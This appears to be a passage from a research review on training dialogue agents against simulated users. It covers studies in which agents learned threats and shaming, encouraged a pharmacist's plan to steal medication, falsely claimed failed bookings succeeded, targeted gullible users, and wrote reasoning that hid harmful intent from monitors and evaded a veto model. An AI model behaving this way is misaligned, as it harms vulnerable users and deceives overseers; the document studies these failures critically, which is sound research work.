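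A change in planners' strategies when a different model plays the seller is better evidence of a problem than low entropy. If most sellers respond well to counter-offers, a good buyer will make many of them and so have low entropy. But real sellers are the same whichever model plays them in simulation. If planners favour very different strategies depending on that model, they cannot all be well suited to real sellers, unless several very different approaches work equally well. The role swap does not show which planner, if any, is well suited to them.

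Chance differences between runs probably don't explain why the simulated user's scores are so much lower, because they should lower the scores for all three roles. Two runs with identical models can still settle on different favourites, and Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how often this happens.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that different simulated users produce different conversations. If one simulated seller agrees early, for example, conversations are shorter and opening moves make up a larger share of all moves, even if the planner's preferences have not changed. Comparing the planners' next choices in the same unfinished conversations would separate learned preferences from this effect, but the study reports no such test.

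The judge's influence is less clear because Huang and colleagues' explanation contradicts their figures. They argue that judges agree about persuasion, where a promise to donate is easy to recognise, and disagree about emotional support, where progress is subjective. If so, changing the judge should matter little in persuasion and a great deal in emotional support. But their convergence scores for the judge are 0.4 in persuasion and 0.8 in emotional support, which would mean that the judge matters more in persuasion. Either the figures or the explanation must be wrong. If the figures are right, the choice of judge changes a persuasion planner's strategies about as much as the choice of simulated seller changes a negotiator's. The study therefore does not justify treating the judge as a minor source of bias.

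### The test of varied personas

If training with one simulated user gives a planner bad habits, training with a more varied group might prevent them. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving simulated users different personalities and decision-making styles, following the method TRIP introduced.

Preference bias rose in all 36 combinations of planner, model and task. The increases ranged from 0.03 to 0.97, with an average of about 0.28. The largest was for GDP-Zero in emotional support with GPT-4.1, where the bias rose from 1.20 to 2.17. (The paper's text attributes this increase to PPDPP, but the table shows that PPDPP's bias rose by only 0.05, from 1.61 to 1.66.)

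The text presents these results as evidence that personas often make bias worse, but a note to the table reports no statistically significant difference between planners with and without personas. Both statements may be true if the researchers tested each pair separately and no single increase was large compared with the noise. A rise in all 36 cases would be extremely unlikely if personas had no effect and the cases were independent, but the cases are not independent because they share models, tasks and probably personas. The experiment therefore provides only suggestive evidence that personas increase bias, and no evidence that they reduce it.

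The main comparison reports TRIP's scores with personas but the other planners' scores without them. TRIP normally trains with varied users, so this is faithful to its design, but it makes the comparison uneven. With GPT-4.1 in negotiation, TRIP's bias was 2.51 with personas and 1.87 without. The main finding still holds, since TRIP without personas had a higher bias than plain prompting in all nine cases.

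Huang and colleagues suggest that personas make simulated users more predictable. A persona described as logical might always respond to appeals to credibility, and an emotional one to appeals to emotion, which a planner could learn to exploit. But a planner that matched its strategy to each persona would use a wider range of strategies overall. Predictability would explain a stronger preference for a few strategies only if most personas responded to the same ones, or if the planner couldn't tell the personas apart.

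Training with varied personas may help a planner succeed with more kinds of simulated user without reducing its preference bias. TRIP persuaded more simulated donors when it had trained with varied users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), randomness in the simulated user's replies helped an agent keep its performance with a different simulator.

### Offering the planners harmful strategies

In their last experiment, Huang and colleagues added harmful strategies to the ordinary ones and trained planners for ten epochs, using GPT-4.1 for the simulation.

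| Task | Harmful strategies on offer |
|---|---|
| Negotiation | Making threats, aggressive demands, subjective criticism |
| Emotional support | Minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting, directing |
| Persuasion | Excessive requests, coercion, shaming, deception |

(The paper mentions four harmful strategies for negotiation but names only these three.) The speaking model was supposed to carry out whichever strategy the planner assigned, and in a preliminary check on 100 samples per task, it did so between 81% and 86% of the time. A planner could therefore sometimes earn a reward for a harmful choice that never appeared in the conversation.

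The two planners in this experiment made harmful choices more often as training went on, and their success rates often rose at the same time. In negotiation, planners that relied heavily on threats reached more deals than those that mostly used acceptable strategies. Success was also higher with directing and minimising in emotional support, and with shaming and excessive requests in persuasion.

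The link between harmful choices and success is weak evidence on its own, because success normally rises during training and could rise alongside harmful choices without depending on them. The steady increase in the share of harmful choices is stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning favours strategies that receive more reward, so the increase suggests that the simulated users and the judge together rewarded harmful strategies more than acceptable ones.

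The researchers added these tactics to the list, much as Lyu and colleagues planted empty answers, so the experiment does not show that planners invent them. A planner with the usual list has no option called "threat" or "shaming", and the experiment does not measure how often such a planner would cause similar harm. The wording could still cause some harm, as it did when PPDPP's mattress buyer made a false statement.

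No real users took part in the study, so it also did not measure harm to anyone. Drawing on research on negotiation, helping and charity, Huang and colleagues argue that threats damage the relationship between buyer and seller, that directive advice does little for a person's ability to cope later, and that shaming discourages donors from giving again. These effects are plausible, but the experiment cannot show how large they would be or whether real people would give in as the simulated users did.

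### The sofa negotiation

The paper's example is a negotiation over a sofa and loveseat. The buyer opens at \$380 and the simulated seller asks for \$550. Six more moves by the buyer bring the price down to \$420.

| Buyer's move | Strategy label | Seller's new price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the style bulky and the fabric dated | Subjective criticism | \$520 | \$30 |
| Warns that the seller may have to pay movers if the set doesn't sell | Threat | \$500 | \$20 |
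| Says that similar sets recently sold for about \$430 | Inform | \$480 | \$20 |
| Offers \$420 in cash as a final price | Aggressive demand | \$450 | \$30 |
| Says that the price is still too high | Counter without a price | \$430 | \$20 |
| Demands \$420 immediately or no deal | Threat | \$420 | \$10 |

Huang and colleagues say that psychological pressure worked here because the simulated seller is too compliant to refuse. The prices are better evidence that the seller was compliant than that the pressure worked. The seller lowered its price after every move, by an average of \$22.50 after the four harmful ones and \$20 after the two ordinary ones. It also sold for \$420 after saying it would prefer to accept no less than \$500. Continuing to talk might have lowered the price about as much as threatening did.

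A planner trained with such a seller could still learn to threaten. If the seller concedes no matter what the buyer does, the reward does not penalize threats, and even a small advantage from making them would add up over many updates. The simulation leaves out the risk that a real seller would end the conversation after an insult.

The strategy labels can also mislead. "\$420 right now or no deal" is labeled a threat, although many buyers would consider it ordinary bargaining. The statement about recent sales is labeled acceptable information, but nothing in the conversation indicates that the buyer had looked up any sales. If the language model made the figure up, the most deceptive line in the negotiation has a harmless label, and anyone who monitors a planner only through its labels would miss it.

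Other simulated sellers are less accommodating. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a buyer who first made no offer, then offered 95% of the asking price, then 98% or 99%, and finally the full price with immediate payment. Ordinary role-playing sellers changed their behaviour most sharply at the full price. The paper's own simulator, which tracks the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, responded more gradually. A buyer could therefore learn quite different lessons about persistence depending on the simulated seller, as the role-swap results would suggest.

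### Results from other research groups

Nobody appears to have repeated the role swap or the experiment with harmful strategies. Kim, Ong and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication when they independently measured PPDPP in *PRINCIPLES*, published a few months before Huang and colleagues' study. They compared the strategies predicted by PPDPP and other methods with the human labels in the recorded conversations.

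| Method | Entropy in emotional support | Entropy in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive (prompting with a list of strategies) | 0.87 | 2.60 |
| ProCoT | 0.90 | 2.60 |
| PPDPP | 0.07 | 1.03 |
| ICL-AIF (a language model proposes strategies freely) | 0.11 | 2.46 |

PPDPP again used a much narrower range of strategies than prompting did. Both methods were compared on the same human-labelled conversations, so PPDPP's low entropy is probably not due only to simulated users steering it into different situations. Kim and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning, and found that PPDPP came to depend on one or two strategies during that training.

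Kim and colleagues found that PPDPP used the narrowest range of strategies in emotional support, but Huang and colleagues, using GPT-4.1, found the narrowest range in persuasion, with an entropy of 1.28 in emotional support. The studies used different models and may have used different lists of strategies. Narrowing seems to be a repeatable result of training PPDPP, but its extent on a given task evidently depends on the set-up.

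ICL-AIF had almost no variety in emotional support despite having no trained planner, so a language model's existing tendencies can produce a similar pattern. Low entropy after training therefore doesn't establish that the simulated reward is the cause. A developer also needs to know how the planner behaved before training.

PPDPP scored well in Kim and colleagues' simulations despite its narrow range of strategies. In persuasion, it had the highest success rate of all the methods (96.7%), just ahead of ProCoT (95.8%). In emotional support, it succeeded 50.8% of the time, far more often than ProCoT (22.3%) but less often than GPT-4o with no list of strategies (55.8%). A developer who looked only at the success rate in persuasion would see no reason to check which strategies PPDPP used.

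Kim and colleagues also had three annotators compare replies to 50 opening messages from another emotional support dataset. The annotators preferred the researchers' new method to PPDPP, and the researchers observed that PPDPP favoured suggestions and tended to repeat itself. In their example, a patient describes years of depression and loneliness and feeling no reason to live. PPDPP chooses to give suggestions immediately, and the reply recommends contacting a mental health professional. That advice may well be right for this patient. It would be much less suitable for someone who mainly wanted to talk, but a planner with an entropy of 0.07 would rarely do anything else.

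Ma and colleagues showed in September 2026 that training against a simulated user doesn't have to lead to such a collapse. They trained Qwen3-14B to choose both the strategy and the words, and compared its strategies before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from Huang and colleagues' study. In emotional support, strategies that soften the conversation rose from 43.2% to 54.4% of choices. In persuasion, strategies that press towards the goal rose from 25.8% to 33.6%, and in negotiation, strategies that seek information rose from 14.2% to 19.8%. The success measure improved on all three tasks.

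These shifts are moderate, but Ma and colleagues sorted the strategies into four broad groups, so a planner could settle on a single strategy within each group without the figures showing it. The shift towards pressing donors for a commitment might be better persuasion or a habit that the simulated donor rewards too readily. The researchers note that some simulated users accept too much and others reject everything, and they call for tests with other simulators and with people.

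The design differs from PPDPP's in several ways that could explain the milder change. The simulated user has an explicit mental state that limits how its attitude can change, the training method restricts the size of each update, and the reward also affects how the model words a strategy. Ma and colleagues did not test which of these features preserved the variety. The reward itself may also matter. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to reduce preference bias, with a reward based on the accuracy and confidence of the model's choice of strategy instead of a simulated user's reaction.

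Ma and colleagues' results also raise doubts about what PPDPP gains from its narrower choices. With GPT-5.5 as the speaking model and 100 test conversations per task, PPDPP performed about as well as plain prompting. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.585 against plain prompting's 0.601 in emotional support, 0.430 against 0.450 in persuasion, and 0.489 against 0.484 in negotiation. PPDPP's original gains came with GPT-3.5, which had more room for improvement. With a stronger speaking model, a developer could get the planner's skewed preferences with almost no improvement, even in simulation.

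## What policies learn when simulated users approve of harm

Huang and colleagues' planners chose threats and shaming from a list that researchers had given them, but a language model that writes its own replies has to come up with harmful ones itself. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether approval from simulated users could teach a safety-trained model to produce such replies. Harmful behaviour emerged or increased in all four settings. When only 2% of the users rewarded harm, the model learned to give its harmful replies specifically to them.

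Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is a small model from 2024 and far behind current ones. The later experiments show how much the effect depends on the set-up, but they also use small models, so they don't show how strong it would be in a leading model today.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Companies have to pay annotators, but users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. The experiment simulates a company that repeatedly retrains a chatbot on these user ratings.

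1. The system draws opening situations from a pool of about 128,000, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, and the policy replies to each.
2. A simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The system averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives to each.
3. The system ranks the conversations by their average rating. The top sixteenth count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
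4. A training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. Unlike methods that need two answers to the same prompt, it works with single replies labelled good or bad. The next round starts with the updated policy.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulates the users, except in the setting about risky actions, where the researchers found its simulated users too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead. In early trials, they trained only on the best-rated conversations, with no thumbs-down examples, and got similar results more slowly and less reliably.

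| Setting | The simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft, and likes to hear support for it | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, table or room, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
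| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The untrained model behaved well, except that it misbehaved in some of the risky-action conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained policy calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

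KTO has no special exploration mechanism, and a safety-trained model seldom writes anything like the advice to the pharmacist. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up slight differences between acceptable replies. A slightly more indulgent reply gets a better rating, and the next round of training starts from a policy that has shifted toward such replies. After several rounds, the policy writes things that the original model would almost never have written.

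In the booking setting, each error message from the tool ended with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. This made it harder for the policy to apologise and try again, which is the most natural honest help, and may have affected the result by pushing the policy towards talking users out of their plans.

### Singling out 2% of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers considered this especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to drink. They therefore mixed susceptible users, whose profiles implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, with users whose profiles implied they made their own decisions. The susceptible users rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice.

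Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users fell.

Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. A policy that can tell the two groups apart earns the most reward by encouraging the susceptible users and giving the others sound advice.

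| Policy (invented ratings, 2% susceptible users) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages susceptible users, gives the rest sound advice | 8.02 |

A policy that can tell the two groups apart maximises its rating by giving each group what it likes, however small the susceptible group is. A policy that must treat everyone alike would get a higher rating from encouragement only if more than 6/11 of users (about 55%) were susceptible.

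Training can pick up targeting even though it raises the average rating in this example by only 0.1, because the training examples come from the extremes of the ranking. The paper's pseudocode ranks all the conversations of a round together, so about 62 out of 1,000 would earn a thumbs-up. If the 20 conversations with susceptible users all got a 9, they would make up almost a third of the positive examples. Keeping only the best-rated conversations can thus give a small group of enthusiastic users influence far out of proportion to its size.

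The policy did not need an explicit statement that a user was gullible. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of the two groups, the researchers replaced that statement with other cues.

- When the only difference in the profiles was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.
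- When the opening messages differed only slightly, the policy struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but had no trouble in two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the policy had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

The last result falls between targeting particular users and treating everyone alike. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots came closer to the latter because they could hardly distinguish users who wanted validation from those who didn't. Access to a user's history may therefore concentrate the harm on fewer people and make it harder to notice.

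### Why standard tests showed little

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and the other checks whether it praises an essay, poem or solution more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Even the policies whose users had all rewarded harm often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy policy with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original.

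None of these tests includes a dependent patient asking for permission to relapse, so none prompts the policy to behave as it does with such a patient. A test with a realistic mix of users would also help little if it reported only an average. A policy that encouraged every susceptible user and nobody else would raise the overall rate of harmful replies by two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Testers would have to score the susceptible users separately to find the problem, but the favourite-colour experiment shows that they may not think of the relevant group.

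The harmful behaviour carried over to untrained topics within the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a policy trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings. The low scores on the standard tests therefore reflect the limits of the tests at least as much as the narrowness of the behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy policy, trained with 10% susceptible users, to write out its motives before replying. They gave it two versions of the same patient, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. When the patient had dependent traits, the policy reasoned that the drug would help him keep working and told him to take some. In the other version, it warned him about relapse. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the patient, so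 a monitor that looked for ill intent would often have found none. These are selected examples, produced with an unusually insistent prompt, and the researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Safety data and a second model's veto

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. The data consisted of pairs of replies that human annotators had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Even when these pairs made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

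A likely reason is that the safety data and the simulated users' feedback rarely favored different responses to the same prompt. The policy could fit the safety data by behaving well on general requests and still win the simulated users' approval by indulging dependent patients.

The second remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before training. The four versions tested were a plain question about harm, a set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

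In booking help, the veto stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model often didn't veto this steering, although its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Users who give up a trip because of a vague doubt may also never find out about the error, which they would have discovered on arrival if they had received a false confirmation.

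As with the blocked patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, training shifted the policy toward a kind of bad reply that the vetoes did not block. In therapy talk and politics, the vetoes mostly worked, since the conversations that passed were much less harmful than average. Yet the policy still produced many replies that the vetoes removed. Training on borderline examples was evidently enough to make the policy more harmful than any single example.

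### Did the researchers build the result in?

Williams and colleagues argue that a policy can learn harmful behavior even if only a small share of users approve of it. Some people prefer validation, judge advice before its consequences arrive, or cannot see what the chatbot has done. This argument answers the objection that their result is unsurprising, since they wrote prompts for users who approve of harm and trained the policy to please them. They concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and users who take the harmful action always have a good experience afterwards.

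The 2% result supports this answer, but only for therapy talk, the one setting in which they varied the share. It shows that if some users reward harm and the policy can distinguish them from other users, training can produce a policy that harms them selectively. It does not show how many such people there are or how consistently they would give high ratings. A real 2% would send a much weaker signal, because simulated users rate every reply according to their prompts, while real people seldom rate anything. A dependent patient might well give a thumbs-down the next morning.

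The objection is weakest for booking help, because almost anyone would be pleased to hear that a booking had gone through. The simulation leaves out the user's later discovery that it had not.

In simulated training, it also matters less whether the approving users are realistic, because the policy will adapt to whatever users are in the pool. A pool can include approving users even if nobody planned to reward harm, as with the validation-seekers in RLVER's pool.

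### What real users approve of

Evidence from real people makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't confirm the whole chain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

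In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values, probably because users express regret in many of these conversations. Users seem to rate harmful conversations lower when they notice the harm, and to approve of some when they don't.

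These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of harmful ones, so this reward did not favour harmful replies as the users' ratings did, but it did not reduce them either.

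Experiments with volunteers have found similar preferences. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, not because its advice was more useful. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people rated an objective chatbot lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 compared with 4.47), while an ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones. Users may penalise bluntness more than they reward extra flattery. Training on their ratings could then make a chatbot less candid without producing advice as extreme as that given to the pharmacist.

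The closest case in a real product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew after users complained of flattery. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, one of several changes that may together have made the model more sycophantic. Willison (2025) highlighted the company's admission that these changes had weakened the main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, tests before release missed the problem, and good ratings from a trial with users outweighed the doubts of some testers. The episode shows that flattery can pass both a developer's tests and a trial with real users, but not how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

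### A later experiment with biased patients

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, also varied the share of users who approve of bad advice, and included a pool with none for comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acted as therapist to patients played by GPT-4o-mini, who rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the 10,000 best-rated conversations and tested it on DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answers contradict its beliefs.

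| Share of biased patients | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Before training, 26.9% of answers were deceptive. The paper stresses the rise at 10%, but the percentages imply a test of only about 180 items, so going from 0% to 10% added roughly four deceptive answers. The rate falls back at 20%, but the increase at 50% and 100% is more convincing. A second training method, KTO, gave a similar rise at 10% but little more beyond that.

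Even when 5% of the patients were biased, the trained models scored lower on another test, which measures honesty under pressure. They scored 44.9 instead of 47.8 with one method and 41.4 instead of 48.0 with the other. The questions in these tests have little to do with therapy, so the training seems to have had some effect on honesty in general. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated patients cannot capture the full range of real ones.

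### Winning over customers, voters and readers

Both of these experiments scripted some users to approve of bad behaviour, but the simulated users in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) were prompted only to choose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained models to win over these users, who played customers, voters and social media readers. The title refers to success in competition at the expense of honesty and safety.

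The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 products, election candidates or news articles, a model wrote two competing messages under instructions to stay faithful to the source. Twenty personas played by GPT-4o-mini each picked one. In the simpler of the two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message most personas preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the personas' comments on both messages.

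On new items, the audience chose a trained model over its untrained version between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table gives the share it flagged.

| Flagged content | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
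| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Flagged content increased in nine of the ten rows. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

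The abstract makes these results look stronger than they are. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise also depends on which grading is used. GPT-4o graded the messages three times, and in two of those gradings the model's rate was the same before and after training.

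The checks are also crude. The disinformation check counts any number missing from the source, so it includes harmless figures and misses false claims that contain no numbers. The populism check counts phrases such as "take back", which many people would not consider deceptive.

What the policy learned also depended partly on who played the user, as it did for Huang and colleagues' planners. The original personas came from a collection that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with plain demographic profiles, the models again learned to win. On average, populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18% relative to the untrained models, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

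El and Zou also had 38 people compare one trained model's descriptions of 49 products with the untrained Llama's. The participants preferred the trained model's descriptions in 56.2% of 925 choices, and the simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. This agreement is unusually close, but the choices are not independent because each participant made many of them.

The test provides much less evidence about deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 descriptions would contain a misrepresentation, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Also, nobody in the test received a product and found that it differed from the description. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. They propose training on real people's choices to find out whether that prevents the problem.

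## Testing whether a gain survives outside the simulation

El and Zou's trial with 38 people was unusual. Researchers more often test a policy with the simulated user it was trained with, or a similar one, so they cannot tell whether the policy would work with a different simulated user.

Testing the policy with a different model simulating the user requires the fewest resources, since it takes only computing time. Comparing simulated users with people requires recorded human conversations. A trial in which people talk to the trained policy requires the most resources, but it is the only one of these tests that directly measures how the policy performs with real users.

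### Changing the simulated user

Cross-simulator evaluation tests a policy against a user simulator that played no part in its training. Baidu's *LOGIGEN* project, which trains customer service agents, is an example. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen-32B, an open-weight model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The two training runs differed only in the simulated user's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. If a model at temperature 1.0 would pick one next word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at 0.1 it would pick the first word 98% of the time, because the ratio between the two probabilities rises to the tenth power, from 1.5 to about 58. A low-temperature user therefore reacts to the same message in nearly the same way every time.

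The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than the one trained at 1.0. Its results with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout training. But when GPT-4.1 played the user on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook it. Testing only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would not have revealed the decline.

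The reward came from a database check, not a judge, so a lenient judge cannot explain the fall. After each of the agent's actions, a program counts the differences between the current database and the correct final one, and the agent earns the share of the original differences that it has removed. If there are ten differences at the start and the agent removes two, it earns 0.2. The agent is penalized for breaking a company rule, and compliments from the simulated user do not affect its reward.

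The agent still depends on the simulated user to find out what the customer wants, which it must know to change the right records. The researchers suggest that the low-temperature agent learned phrases that reliably got extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. If those phrases failed with GPT-4.1, the agent would change the wrong records or none. The same check scored both tests, so the fall belongs to the part of the gap between proxy and true value that comes from the simulated users.

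The experiment appears to have had only one run at each temperature, and GPT-4.1 is another language model, not a person. A fall from a peak counts as reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense only if the agent ends up worse than it started. But the experiment shows that an exact, rule-based reward does not protect against a predictable user.

LOGIGEN's best agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. This headline result is in doubt because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and this test. Several competing models were tested with GPT-4.1 as the user instead, so the ranking reflects differences between the simulated users as well as between the agents.

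Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues found a similar pattern in spoken dialogue systems for booking flights (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, 2005). A strategy learned with a crude user model scored 129.9 with that model, above the best hand-written system's 108.2, but only 62.9 with a more sophisticated one. Strategies learned with the better models also worked with the crude one. However, every learned strategy opened by asking for all four pieces of information at once, because none of the simulated users objected.

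A single replacement user may share the training simulator's habits, so it is safer to use several. In Meta's *MIMESIS* project, researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with a simulator fine-tuned on human conversations. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine users that neither had trained with, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and four specialised simulators. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with every user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1, so one user's quirks cannot explain the difference. The comparison shows which training simulator worked better, but not how much of either agent's gain carried over, because it leaves out the untrained agent.

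A developer can also make the new simulated user difficult. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the user's tactics and kept the versions that made the agent fail most. The user may reveal information late or keep pressing an unresolved point, but it must still supply everything the task requires, stay consistent and pursue its goal. Language models check these conditions, and the researchers discard conversations that violate them.

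Using at most 20 trial conversations per task, the search found tactics for the simulated user that cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's success on τ-bench's retail tasks from 59% to 38%. The estimated chance of succeeding in four out of four attempts fell from 32% to 10%. These figures don't predict success with people, because the search tailors the simulated user to each task and agent. But the method needs few conversations to find weaknesses that testing with a cooperative simulated user wouldn't reveal.

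### Comparing simulated users with people

When a policy does well with one simulator and badly with another, the second simulator may be less realistic. Checking this requires data from people. Zhou and colleagues studied 451 people and 31 simulators on the customer service tasks of τ-bench. Their User-Sim Index averages six scores, each out of 100.

| Part of the index | What it compares | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People |
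|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much users reveal, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
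| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The last column shows how closely separate groups of people agreed, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched people most closely on reactions to errors and on outcomes, and least closely in how it wrote.

The first four rows rest on how often a feature appears in users' messages. If the simulator's rate is $M$ and the human rate is $H$, the score for that feature is

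$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × (2 × 1.0) / (29.0 + 1.0), or about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The score in the outcomes row is 100 minus the average difference in success rate, in percentage points. The score in the ratings row is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's survey answers, as a percentage of the scale.

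One of the retail tasks illustrates excessive cooperation. The agent asked a customer for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only the name and postcode, had to repeat them after an error, and could not say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, mentioned without further prompting that it didn't have the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It took three turns, compared with eight for the human.

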